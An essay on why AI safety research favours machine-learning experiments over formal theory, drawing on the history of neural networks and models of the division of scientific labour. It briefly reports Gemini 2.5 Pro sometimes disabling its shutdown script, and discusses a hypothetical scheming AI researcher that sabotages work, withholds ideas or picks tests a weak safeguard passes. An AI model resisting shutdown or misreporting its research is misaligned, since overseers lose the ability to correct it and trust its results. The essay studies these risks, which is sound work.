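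Researchers also disagree about whether the bargain was a good one. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because statisticians had advised locking test data away but machine-learning researchers put it online for everyone, with great success. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be at the centre of machine-learning research, is more critical. It cites evidence that a model's lead often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported gain. But it objects just as much to judging papers by intricate theorems or by guarantees in idealised settings. Koch and Peterson think no one can say whether a monoculture builds knowledge better or worse than basic science does.

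### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can become dominant because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She calls this winning the hardware lottery. A good idea that doesn't suit the existing hardware and software can look like a failure, which can delay progress.

Deep learning fits this description well. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, had nearly the same design as one Yann LeCun built in 1989. Its creators trained it on graphics cards developed for video games, which allowed them to use eight hidden layers and 60 million parameters, up from three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters in LeCun's network. Support vector machines and Bayesian models could not make nearly as much use of the same chips, or of a dataset as large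 as ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures.

It is hard to define a "superior" method without reference to the machines people have. A method that needs chips nobody makes is worse for now, whatever it might achieve later. Hooker's idea is more useful for explaining why a winning method stays ahead, which it does through a form of increasing returns. After deep learning won, companies invested in chips, data and software to suit it, and she warns that specialised hardware makes it increasingly costly to pursue ideas that need something else.

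Hooker's account implies that moving from sparse autoencoders to control should be easy, because both run on the same chips. Hardware does not stop anyone from proving theorems either, but it affects formal work indirectly. Better chips let experimenters run more tests in a year but did almost nothing for theorists until AI systems began to write proofs. So the gap in visible output between experimenters and theorists would have widened even if nobody had become less interested in theory.

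### What does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get biomedical scientists to change direction, by studying how they responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered funding for particular subjects. A typical call set aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a subject as narrow as brain tumours in children, as he explains in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, the data came from 2002 to 2009, and Myers measured how close a call was to a scientist's earlier work by how much terminology it shared with her published abstracts. If scientists apply only to calls that resemble their earlier work, money has little power to redirect them.

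Scientists mostly applied for projects close to their own work. According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a starting level of about $330,000. The published abstract gives no amount, but still says that a small change requires substantial funding and that the switching costs of science are large.

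The change may still be worth its high price. In the draft, Myers thought directed and undirected research had quite similar costs and benefits. By 2020 he viewed targeted grants more favourably, concluding that they may attract more productive scientists, whose work could more than cover the additional cost.

If AI safety researchers behave similarly, even a move from sparse autoencoders to AI control will require some incentive, and most people will move only to neighbouring subjects. The surveys of AI safety are consistent with this, since most of the visible movement out of sparse autoencoders was to other interpretability topics. A move to agent foundations should require a considerably larger incentive, because an experimenter's abstracts share few terms with that literature.

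But the dollar figures do not carry over. A biomedical scientist who changes topic may need new equipment and staff, while a theorist needs little beyond a salary. Myers's estimate also refers to funding "in expectation", because applicants may not win. A one-in-five chance of a $1 million grant is worth about $200,000, before counting the work of applying. A charity offering a researcher a definite post could probably get the same response with a smaller advertised sum.

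A more serious problem for the objector is that shared vocabulary is a poor measure of shared method. Someone who moves from sparse autoencoders to heuristic explanations will still write about neural networks, so by Myers's measure her work has hardly changed, even though her method has. Another researcher could move from interpreting image models to testing safeguards for AI agents, which would change most of her vocabulary, and still run experiments. To estimate the cost of changing method, one would have to record how researchers support their claims as well as the words in their abstracts.

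### What happens to the work afterwards?

A researcher who changes topics may also get less attention for her new work. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Ryan Hill and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. They found that new work has less impact the further its author has moved from earlier topics, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025). The penalty appeared in every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over time. A *Nature* editorial, summarised in Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, responded by calling for institutions to encourage and celebrate such moves.

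On this evidence, a researcher's first paper after moving from interpretability to control should be cited slightly less than another interpretability paper would have been, and the first paper after a move to formal work should be cited much less. Part of that larger drop would come from formal work having fewer potential readers, however good it is, rather than from the researcher's inexperience. Citations measure attention, and citation databases generally miss forum posts, where AI safety researchers also publish many of their results. People who change direction may also differ from those who stay. Some move because their old work was going badly, and their next papers might have done poorly anyway.

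Machine learning is one case where sticking with earlier work was a mistake. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists active in top machine-learning venues in the decade before AlexNet appeared in 2012. Those who stayed close to their earlier work published more, but their papers had less impact after 2012. The scientists who moved furthest had the most impact per person. Most made only moderate changes, and those who had been successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly.

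These two studies suggest that where a researcher moves matters as well as how far. A statistician who took up deep learning in 2013 was adopting a method with a fast-growing audience. A safety researcher who turns to formal work today will have a smaller audience than before, so Hill and colleagues' penalty is probably the better guide to her prospects. If AI-written proofs made formal work grow quickly, researchers who had moved to it early might do as well as those who took up deep learning in 2013.

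Even researchers who moved in the right direction published less. Suppose one researcher stays put and publishes four papers a year that get 20 citations each, while another retrains and publishes two that get 50 each. The second gets more citations, 100 against 80, but a funder who looks at the first year, before the citations arrive, sees two papers against four. Bao and colleagues note that conferences can welcome a new approach faster than funding agencies, which have fixed panels and long grant cycles, so conferences may reward a scientist whom funding agencies penalise. AI safety could well be different, because a single charitable funder could change course faster than the conferences do.

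Bao and colleagues limit their claims to fast shifts in fields organised around conferences, and their results are associations. All these averages come from much larger populations than AI safety. Ten people moving to formal work would double a small agenda but would barely change an average over 5,000 scientists, let alone 25.8 million papers. Changing method is probably easier in AI safety because the field is young, and many of its researchers would lose only a few years of specialised work. The field's small size makes changing harder, because anyone who turns to proofs will find few colleagues working on them.

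### How neural networks came back

Researchers once neglected neural networks. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt promoted the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, and told the press it would do great things. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that such networks could not solve a class of simple problems.

One such problem is controlling a staircase lamp that has a switch at each end and should be lit when exactly one switch is up. A perceptron gives the switches weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the weights of the switches that are up, and lights the lamp if the total exceeds a threshold *t*.

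- When both switches are down, the total is 0 and the lamp must stay off, so *t* is at least 0.
- When one switch is up, the lamp must light, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*.
- When both are up, the total *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*. The lamp lights when it should be off.

Adding a layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit in that layer turns on if at least one switch is up, another turns on if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. The proof therefore applied only to networks without such a layer, but researchers in 1969 had no good general way to train networks that had one.

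Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the standard history, which holds that *Perceptrons* showed progress with neural networks was impossible and that the field rightly abandoned them. He argues that this history was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own authorities and system for distributing resources, and that researchers working on the problem interpreted the results in various ways. His earlier *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) treats the end of the controversy separately for Rosenblatt and two other research groups. Papert (1988), who admitted that he was not a neutral observer, compared the standard history to a fairy tale in which he had been given a role.

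Computing costs may explain more of the decline than the proof or the politics. In a discussion of the essay *The perceptron controversy*, one commenter argues that early computers worked by using as little silicon as possible, whereas a neural network with many parallel connections would have needed an unaffordable amount. If so, the researchers who left neural networks around 1970 had a good reason, and the field was not locked out of a method it could have used. But the cost of silicon doesn't explain why people came to believe that mathematics had settled the question, which is what Olazaran set out to explain.

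Neural networks returned in two stages. In 1986, 17 years after *Perceptrons*, David Rumelhart and colleagues revived interest by drawing attention to backpropagation, which trains the inner layers by working backwards from the errors in the output. But the networks remained slow and fiddly to train, and by the early 2000s many researchers preferred support vector machines and Bayesian models. A small group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics cards could greatly speed up training. ImageNet supplied the data, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, 43 years after *Perceptrons*. Papers on neural networks multiplied the following year.

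The new idea was thus enough to revive the method, but to become dominant it also needed cheap computing, a large dataset and a test that its opponents accepted. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the community might have taken many more years to embrace it, or might still not have done so. Benchmarks let researchers show that an unpopular method worked, which gave everyone a reason to adopt it. This is compatible with Koch and Peterson's complaint, which concerns what happened after deep learning became dominant.

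A minority of AI safety researchers has persisted with formal work, but they have no equivalent of ImageNet. They would need a contest that experimenters respect and that researchers using proofs could win by a wide margin. Verified software might provide one. It is much harder to imagine a benchmark score that would vindicate agent foundations.

The story of neural networks is also famous because they came back. People seldom tell the stories of methods that stayed abandoned, such as rule-based speech recognition, which lost to statistical methods in 1988 and never regained its position. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whom Klinger and colleagues quote, takes hope for his own work from the history of backpropagation, but thinks it "might take another couple decades". In 2023, MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence in about nine years. If they were roughly right,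 a formal approach that took as long to revive as neural networks did after 1969 would come too late to make those systems safe.

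## Is the concentration on machine learning a product of history or of good reasons?

Most AI safety research consists of experiments on neural networks. Five possible explanations are lock-in, the lack of usable results from formal work, the fact that today's advanced AI systems are neural networks, the years it takes to train theorists and prove theorems, and a short deadline. A short deadline would be a good reason to avoid slow methods, whatever their merits. A satisfactory explanation has to fit the facts that researchers change agendas fairly quickly within machine learning and that formal work has been slow to recover.

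### Five explanations

Lock-in is consistent with both the quick turnover among agendas and the concentration on machine learning, because shared tools make it easy to move between experimental agendas and hard to leave them all. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that changing method always takes some effort. Even a chemist who already knows a second technique may need weeks to prepare her laboratory and read the literature, and a new kind of experiment can take months to learn. Hiring then preserves the choice of method, since a Copernican astronomer on an appointments committee is unlikely to pick a follower of Ptolemy. If lock-in is the main explanation, there should be some experimenters who believe formal work is more promising but still don't do it.

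Lock-in better explains why a concentration lasts than how it began. Increasing returns inside AI safety should have favoured formal work in the mid-2010s, so the success of deep learning in the rest of AI probably started the move to machine learning.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, was blunt about the lack of usable results. In 2023 he wrote that he was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would lead to aligned systems. He was also sceptical of the Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments, though he respected its founder, Paul Christiano. If researchers simply leave agendas that disappoint them, that would explain both the decline of agent foundations and DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders. In that case, a theorem that made a real system safer should bring people back within a year or two.

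But a method that few people use will produce few results, even if it is a good one. Suppose someone gives formal work a 50% chance of being able to solve an important safety problem, and thinks that, if it can, a few dozen people working for a decade would have a 20% chance of showing it. After a decade without success, her confidence should fall only to about 44%. If she had put that chance at 80%, her confidence should fall to about 17%. Theorists can therefore defend formal work in the way Aschenbrenner defends alignment research as a whole. He argues that its slow progress is almost no evidence that the problem is unsolvable, because so little effort had gone into it.

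Many researchers would give a simpler reason, that today's advanced AI systems are neural networks and safety researchers should study the systems that might be dangerous. DeepMind's interpretability team defends its work this way. If they are right, we should expect turnover, because each generation of models brings new behaviour to study, as reasoning models did in 2024. We should also expect formal work on neural networks to do better than formal work on idealised agents. This has roughly happened, since ARC's agenda has survived and mathematical groups such as Timaeus and Simplex have appeared, while MIRI closed its agent foundations team. However, researchers can prove theorems about neural networks as well as run experiments on them, so this reason explains their choice of topic better than their choice of method.

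Eliezer Yudkowsky is the most striking advocate of the view that short timelines explain the concentration on machine learning, because he once led the work that he now thinks has too little time to matter. People in a hurry also drop doubtful projects quickly, which would produce turnover. If hurry is the main cause, researchers who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 30 years should do more formal work than those who expect it in three. Short timelines need not rule out formal work, though. Suppose a theory needs 15 years and there is a 30% chance that we have that long. Other things being equal, the theory must be worth a little over three times as much as a result that is useful now to justify working on it. Someone who thinks a theory of trustworthy agents would be worth ten times as much should still work on it.

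Wentworth thinks the core problems take years of preparation, which supports the explanation from training. A theorist's proofs may then take years more. On this view, formal work is only delayed. If funders began paying for 20 new theorists a year in 2026 and each needed six years of training, the number of theorists wouldn't grow until 2032, but would then grow by 20 a year. Training can't be the only obstacle, because MATS mentors ranked about twice as many theory applicants in 2026 as got offers.

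| Explanation | Why researchers change experimental agendas quickly | Why formal work recovers slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock-in | Shared tools make these moves cheap | Leaving means giving up the shared tools |
| Few usable formal results | People drop whatever disappoints them | Theory has given them little reason to return |
| Advanced AI systems are neural networks | New models raise new problems | Theorems about idealised agents seem irrelevant |
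| Short timelines | Nobody wants to persist with a doubtful project | Theory would arrive too late |
| Slow training and slow proofs | Retraining takes weeks | Retraining takes years |

Each explanation fits both the fast turnover and the slow recovery at least roughly, so we can't tell from this contrast which explanation is right. We need to look at the arguments for experiments.

### The case for experiment

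Aschenbrenner argues mainly from the history of deep learning, where nearly all progress has come from trying things, often crude tricks and hunches, with little help from sophisticated theory. He expects people to align deep learning systems in the same way. He also thought the opportunity was new, since in 2023 researchers could run experiments on questions they could only discuss five years earlier.

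The analogy is good for problems that show up in testing. A team that wants a more accurate model can try 50 tricks, keep the three that work and lose only some computing time on the rest. It is harder to learn from failures when the goal is a model that never betrays its users, because the failure that matters may be rare, or the model may hide it. Trial and error has worked well in deep learning for improving what people can measure, and much of the dispute is about whether safety can be measured this way.

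He also pointed to the supply of researchers, estimating that there were about 300 in alignment and at least 100,000 in machine learning. If safety problems look like machine-learning problems, the field can recruit from a group about 300 times its size. This is a good reason to prefer experiments, although it depends on the popularity of machine learning rather than on what experiments can reveal. It is also an example of increasing returns, so it can be used both to defend the concentration on machine learning and to argue that the field is locked in.

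Aschenbrenner was dissatisfied with the experimental work of the time. He compared mechanistic interpretability to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics when someone is about to switch it on. He called the plan of improving safety techniques step by step, with help from AI systems, "underwhelmingly unambitious". He preferred work that starts with an argument about which methods might still work when models are smarter than their supervisors, then tests those methods on current models. His example was a technique for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on people to label its answers. Abstract reasoning is important in this approach, but researchers still judge the methods by experiment.

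A different argument is that people can judge some kinds of research better than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith asks which kinds of safety research we could safely hand over to AI systems, and he sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work mainly by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes or whether the mathematics is correct. They can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, mostly just by thinking about it, and humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement there. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment research because much of it is normal science.

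Carlsmith's argument doesn't favour experiments over proofs, though defenders of experiment often find it useful. He counts mathematics and logic as normal science because the methods for checking them are strong and well established. In agent foundations, he would find the choice of definitions hard to evaluate. Readers can check that a theorem about trust follows from its assumptions, but they may argue for years about whether those assumptions describe trust.

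Proof may even have an advantage if the researcher is an AI system secretly working against its developers. Carlsmith warns that such a system might sabotage its research or withhold good ideas, so people would need stricter ways to evaluate what it produces. A computer can check a formal proof, so people don't have to trust its author. An experiment gives the system more chances to cheat, for instance by choosing the one test that a weak safeguard passes. However, a valid proof of the wrong statement would not help, and a hostile system could exploit a badly chosen definition.

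Carlsmith still favours doing empirical work first. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how models generalise, how to detect scheming and how to help people evaluate answers they couldn't check alone. The results would make it safer to automate conceptual research later. He considers several common arguments that empirical methods are inadequate for alignment and doesn't find them decisive.

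### What present systems may not show

The main objection to relying on experiments is that the decisive problems may not occur in any system we can now test. Aschenbrenner himself describes one, in which a business asks a future model for a plan and the model proposes a long series of actions and a lot of code. Nobody at the company can tell whether the plan breaks the law. Current training relies on people rating a model's behaviour, which works only if they can recognise bad behaviour. An experiment in which the supervisors understand every answer doesn't reproduce this difficulty. Researchers can imitate it by having weak supervisors oversee a stronger model, but they have to argue that the imitation is close enough.

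In a discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter argued that many fields advance through small improvements that combine easily. Better training data, network designs and optimisers each improve a model, and people can work on them separately. He guessed that careful use of current safety techniques might reduce the risk of handing control to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%. The reply was that AI will certainly change in fundamental ways before then, and that small advances within one approach seldom survive such a change. An AI assistant might also write safety research that looks good to its users but fails on later systems.

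A mechanical engineer said that the hard part of designing a surgical robot is usually working out the requirements, such as which tools the robot must hold and how far it must move. If the requirements are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In an established industry the requirements are well known, so most of the remaining work is small improvements. AI safety may be more like the surgical robot, since people still disagree about what a safe superintelligence would have to do. But requirements often become clear only after someone has built a prototype and watched surgeons use it, so the example also gives some support to an experimental approach.

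Defenders of mathematical safety work make several points that don't depend on today's experiments being useless.

- Foundational research identified problems years before anyone could test for them, and many machine-learning agendas now study those problems.
- Nobody knows how long we have. If policy and close supervision keep early AGI in check for a decade or two, theorists will have that time to prepare for more powerful systems.
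- Techniques that work on systems of roughly human ability may fail on much stronger ones.
- A good mathematician is not necessarily a good machine-learning engineer, so paying her to prove theorems takes little away from experiments.
- Theorems about hypothetical agents are less likely than most safety research to help companies build more powerful AI.

One sympathetic reader noted a weakness in the last point. He had kept several ideas to himself for over a year because work on the limits of planning can also suggest how to build a better planner. The point about mathematicians is stronger when money is plentiful, since a funder who can pay only one salary still has to choose whom to fund.

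Resistance to shutdown is a good test of the claim that theory identifies problems early. Soares and colleagues described the danger in 2015, ten years before Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled its shutdown script. But their analysis wouldn't have explained Gemini's behaviour, which DeepMind's researchers traced by experiment to conflicting instructions. A model that understood its instructions perfectly and still resisted shutdown would be much closer to the danger Soares and colleagues described.

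### Should a field keep a minority method?

A field with hundreds of researchers doesn't have to choose just one method, even if one is better. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows that a community can do badly even if every member reasons well. He imagines that the evidence for two chemical theories stands at 51 to 49 until an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reverses it in 1787. If every chemist always follows the better-supported theory, they all change sides within a short time. Someone who wanted chemistry to reach the truth would prefer a few of them to switch more slowly.

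Kitcher gives a real example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Geology benefited from du Toit's work, even if he was being unreasonable in pursuing it.

Kitcher then turns from theories to methods, with an example in which chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or guess and build models out of something like toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual a better chance, so everyone uses them, and they are "still working on the problem." To find a better way to divide the chemists between the methods, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that the method succeeds if a given number of people work on it.

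Suppose a field has 100 researchers. If *n* of them use method A and the other *m* = 100 − *n* use method B, the chances of success are

- 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/30)) for A,
- 0.3(1 − e^(−*m*/10)) for B.

Approach A has at most a 60% chance of success and approach B at most 30%, however many people join. The numbers are invented, but A could stand for experiments and B for proof. The expected number of successes is the sum of the two chances.

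| Researchers on A / B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Expected successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 / 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 72 / 28 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best split is found where moving one more person would make no difference, so that A and B gain equally from an extra researcher:

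0.02e^(−*n*/30) = 0.03e^(−(100 − *n*)/10).

The solution is *n* ≈ 72, which leaves 28 people for B, even though B's ceiling is half as high. Once A has 72 people, another one adds very little. If everyone starts on A, moving the first ten people to B lowers A's chance of success by about one percentage point and gives B a 19% chance.

Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so 0.83 is also the chance that somebody solves the problem. If instead the methods succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, the best split moves to about 76 and 24. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 67%, compared with 58% if everyone works on A.

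Even someone who thought much less of B would want a few people to use it. If its ceiling were 3% instead of 30%, the best split would be about 89 on A and 11 on B, though the gain over putting everyone on A would be only about 0.01. B's best share falls to zero when its ceiling is below roughly 0.7%. So a person can think formal work will probably fail and still want the field to support it, unless she thinks it is almost hopeless or very slow to benefit from extra people.

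### How people end up on one method

Researchers may not reach the best split on their own. With a 72–28 split between A and B, A has a 55% chance of success and B only 28%, so anyone who only wants to use the successful method will leave B. If everyone reasons like this, the split becomes 100–0.

Kitcher finds that selfish researchers can do better. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Each researcher then compares the methods by dividing each one's chance of success by the number of people using it. In the example above, nobody gains by switching once 65 people use A and 35 use B. The expected number of successes is then 0.82, which is close to the best possible.

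This works because B gives good returns to the first person who tries it. If a method needs a critical mass, the selfish community can get stuck too. For such cases, Kitcher uses an S-shaped return function, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose B follows this curve and needs 20 people to reach its 30% ceiling, while all 100 researchers are on A. Each has about a 0.58% chance of the prize. Someone who moves to B alone has a chance of about 0.22%, so nobody moves. Two people who move together get 0.42% each, which is still too low, but three get about 0.61% each, which is more than they had on A.

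Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory heads can solve this problem by taking their students with them when they change method. A funder who hires a small group of theorists could have the same effect. The example also shows how a method can go unused for lack of a few colleagues, even if a fifth of the field should be using it.

Viola thinks Kitcher's account leaves out too much. Researchers don't move freely between methods, so creating diversity through doctoral programmes and hiring is more efficient than moving people later. Funders also matter, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in reply to Kitcher. Viola's example is the Human Brain Project, in which the European Commission backed an attempt to simulate the brain on computers. Almost 800 scientists signed a letter of protest in 2014, partly because they feared the project would neglect cognitive neuroscience. A single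 funder can shape a field's choice of method in this way, and Coefficient Giving could do so in AI safety.

Viola also describes Michael Strevens's work on herding, which fits AI safety rather well. When nobody can objectively measure a project's success for several years, scientists have to rely on one another's opinion of it. An unpopular project may lose its funding before it produces definite results, so people avoid it and too many work on the popular method instead. A theorist starting a long project has this worry.

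Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg object to the assumptions in models like Kitcher's, where scientists respond rationally to rewards, choose from a fixed list of projects, know what everyone else is doing and know each method's return function. The last assumption is especially unrealistic for AI safety, where nobody knows whether the ceiling for formal work is 30% or 0.3%. In other models, scientists can disagree about what counts as a good result, and each standard has increasing returns as more people adopt it. Kitcher's conclusions don't always hold in these models. Experimenters and theorists in AI safety disagree partly about what counts as a good result.

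Weisberg and Muldoon argued for diversity using a model of scientists searching a landscape of possible approaches. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that this argument contains errors and doesn't establish a reason to divide the work. They also show that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy. The example with 100 researchers doesn't rely on that model, but it does assume diminishing returns. If the hundredth experimenter is as useful as the tenth, the case for a minority method is much weaker.

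### Diversity that lasts long enough

A field that gives up a method also stops learning about it. Zollman (2009) illustrates this with research on stomach ulcers. By the early 20th century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived in the human stomach, but he had used a stain that made the relevant species hard to see. Most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory for the next two decades. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacteria cause ulcers.

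In Zollman's model, researchers choose repeatedly between two methods with unknown success rates. Each uses the method she currently thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. Groups in which each researcher had only two neighbours settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results. In a fully connected group, an unlucky run of results could convince everyone at once that the better method was worse. Nobody would then use it, so no new evidence would correct the mistake.

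Researchers with stubborn initial beliefs had a similar advantage, because they were slower to change their minds after unlucky results. But stubborn researchers who also heard little from one another often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concludes that the benefit comes from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the options and then ends.

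*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports simulations of this kind with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's simulations, the methods' success rates differed by only 0.001. With ten researchers and rates of 0.50 and 0.51, the sparse network's advantage was less than two percentage points, and it vanished once the better rate reached 0.525. The advantage also mostly disappeared in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the sparse network found the better method in every run and the full network did so in 99.12% of runs, but the sparse network took 1,977 rounds on average and the full network 20.

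Limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and methods that perform almost equally well. An earlier draft by Rosenstock and colleagues called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". Their finding is a reason to ignore any advice that theorists should stop reading experimental papers. It is a much weaker reason to close a minority agenda, because limited communication loses its advantage when everyone finds the better method anyway. AI safety is closer to the hard cases because it has few researchers and poor evidence, though its two methods may differ a lot in how well they work.

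Neither model fits AI safety perfectly. Zollman's researchers get a result every round and can correct themselves, but in AI safety the most important test, on a system much more capable than people, may happen only once. If so, waiting for evidence to end the disagreement is riskier than in medicine, and Kitcher's approach, dividing the work in advance, seems the better guide.

### Did MIRI discredit agent foundations?

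A theorist once funded by MIRI thinks that its public pessimism discredited a whole line of research. MIRI had created the agent foundations agenda, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind would fail. Its predictions of disaster also gave people a reason to disregard its view. If MIRI was right, they were doomed whatever they worked on, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

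On this account, MIRI's verdict affected agent foundations the way Palmer's study affected the bacterial theory of ulcers in Zollman's telling. An influential source announced a negative conclusion, and people stopped collecting the evidence that might have overturned it. The comparison has two weaknesses. Later researchers who analysed the ulcer literature argue that the case doesn't show harm from too much communication. Also, Palmer reported an observation, while MIRI's leaders were judging their own programme after years of work on it, and such a judgment deserves some weight.

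But the theorist doubts that MIRI's results were a fair test of the method. She says MIRI made solid contributions but was badly organised, gave too little attention to earlier research and was something of an echo chamber. If she is right, another group might have achieved much more with the same kind of mathematics. She runs a mathematical programme herself, so she has an interest in saying this, although she admits she found it uncomfortable to criticise an organisation that had paid her.

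Funders still backed formal work after the January 2024 announcement. ARIA set up Safeguarded AI that year, and the UK AI Security Institute followed with the Alignment Project in 2025. Any lasting damage from MIRI's pessimism may therefore be confined to agent foundations, where Demski had trouble finding a grant. Even there, the effect of the pessimism would be hard to separate from the effect of losing the salaries MIRI had paid.

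### Which explanations can be true together?

All five explanations can be true at once, and some of them overlap. Training a theorist takes years, which is part of what would lock an experimenter in, and short timelines make those years matter more. The lack of formal results may partly be an effect of lock-in, since a method with few researchers will have few results. One plausible history is that researchers moved to neural networks for good reasons around 2016, and that tools, hiring and reputation have since made the choice hard to reverse. Those reasons might still hold today, in which case the field would be locked into a choice that is still right.

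The explanations conflict only when someone claims that one of them fully explains the concentration on machine learning. For example, if formal work has had a fair trial and failed, adding theorists should achieve little, but if it has only been short of people, adding theorists should help once they have trained.

A survey could separate the explanations by asking researchers when they expect AGI and what they work on. If those who expect it in 30 years are just as likely to run experiments as those who expect it in three, hurry isn't the main cause. The survey would have to include people who considered the field and stayed out, because those with long timelines may have felt less need to join.

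AI systems that write proofs would provide another test. If slow proofs are the main obstacle to formal work, it should grow as soon as theorists can use such systems. If the main obstacle is a lack of usable results, it should grow only after one of the new theorems makes a real system safer. But growth would not be evidence against past lock-in, because these systems would also make it easier to change methods.

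The idea that safety researchers simply study the systems companies build would be tested if a different kind of system replaced neural networks. If researchers turned at once to experiments on the new system, that would show that they follow the technology when choosing topics, but their attachment to experiments would still need another explanation.

An easier way to get evidence would be to survey the 39 theory applicants whom MATS mentors ranked in 2026 but who got no offer. Two years later, someone could ask them what they are doing and what they would have preferred to do. If many run experiments but would take a paid theory post, the shortage of posts is holding formal work back. If they are still studying mathematics, their formal work may only be delayed. If they now think experiments are more useful, their reasons would be worth hearing, particularly from those who have tried both.
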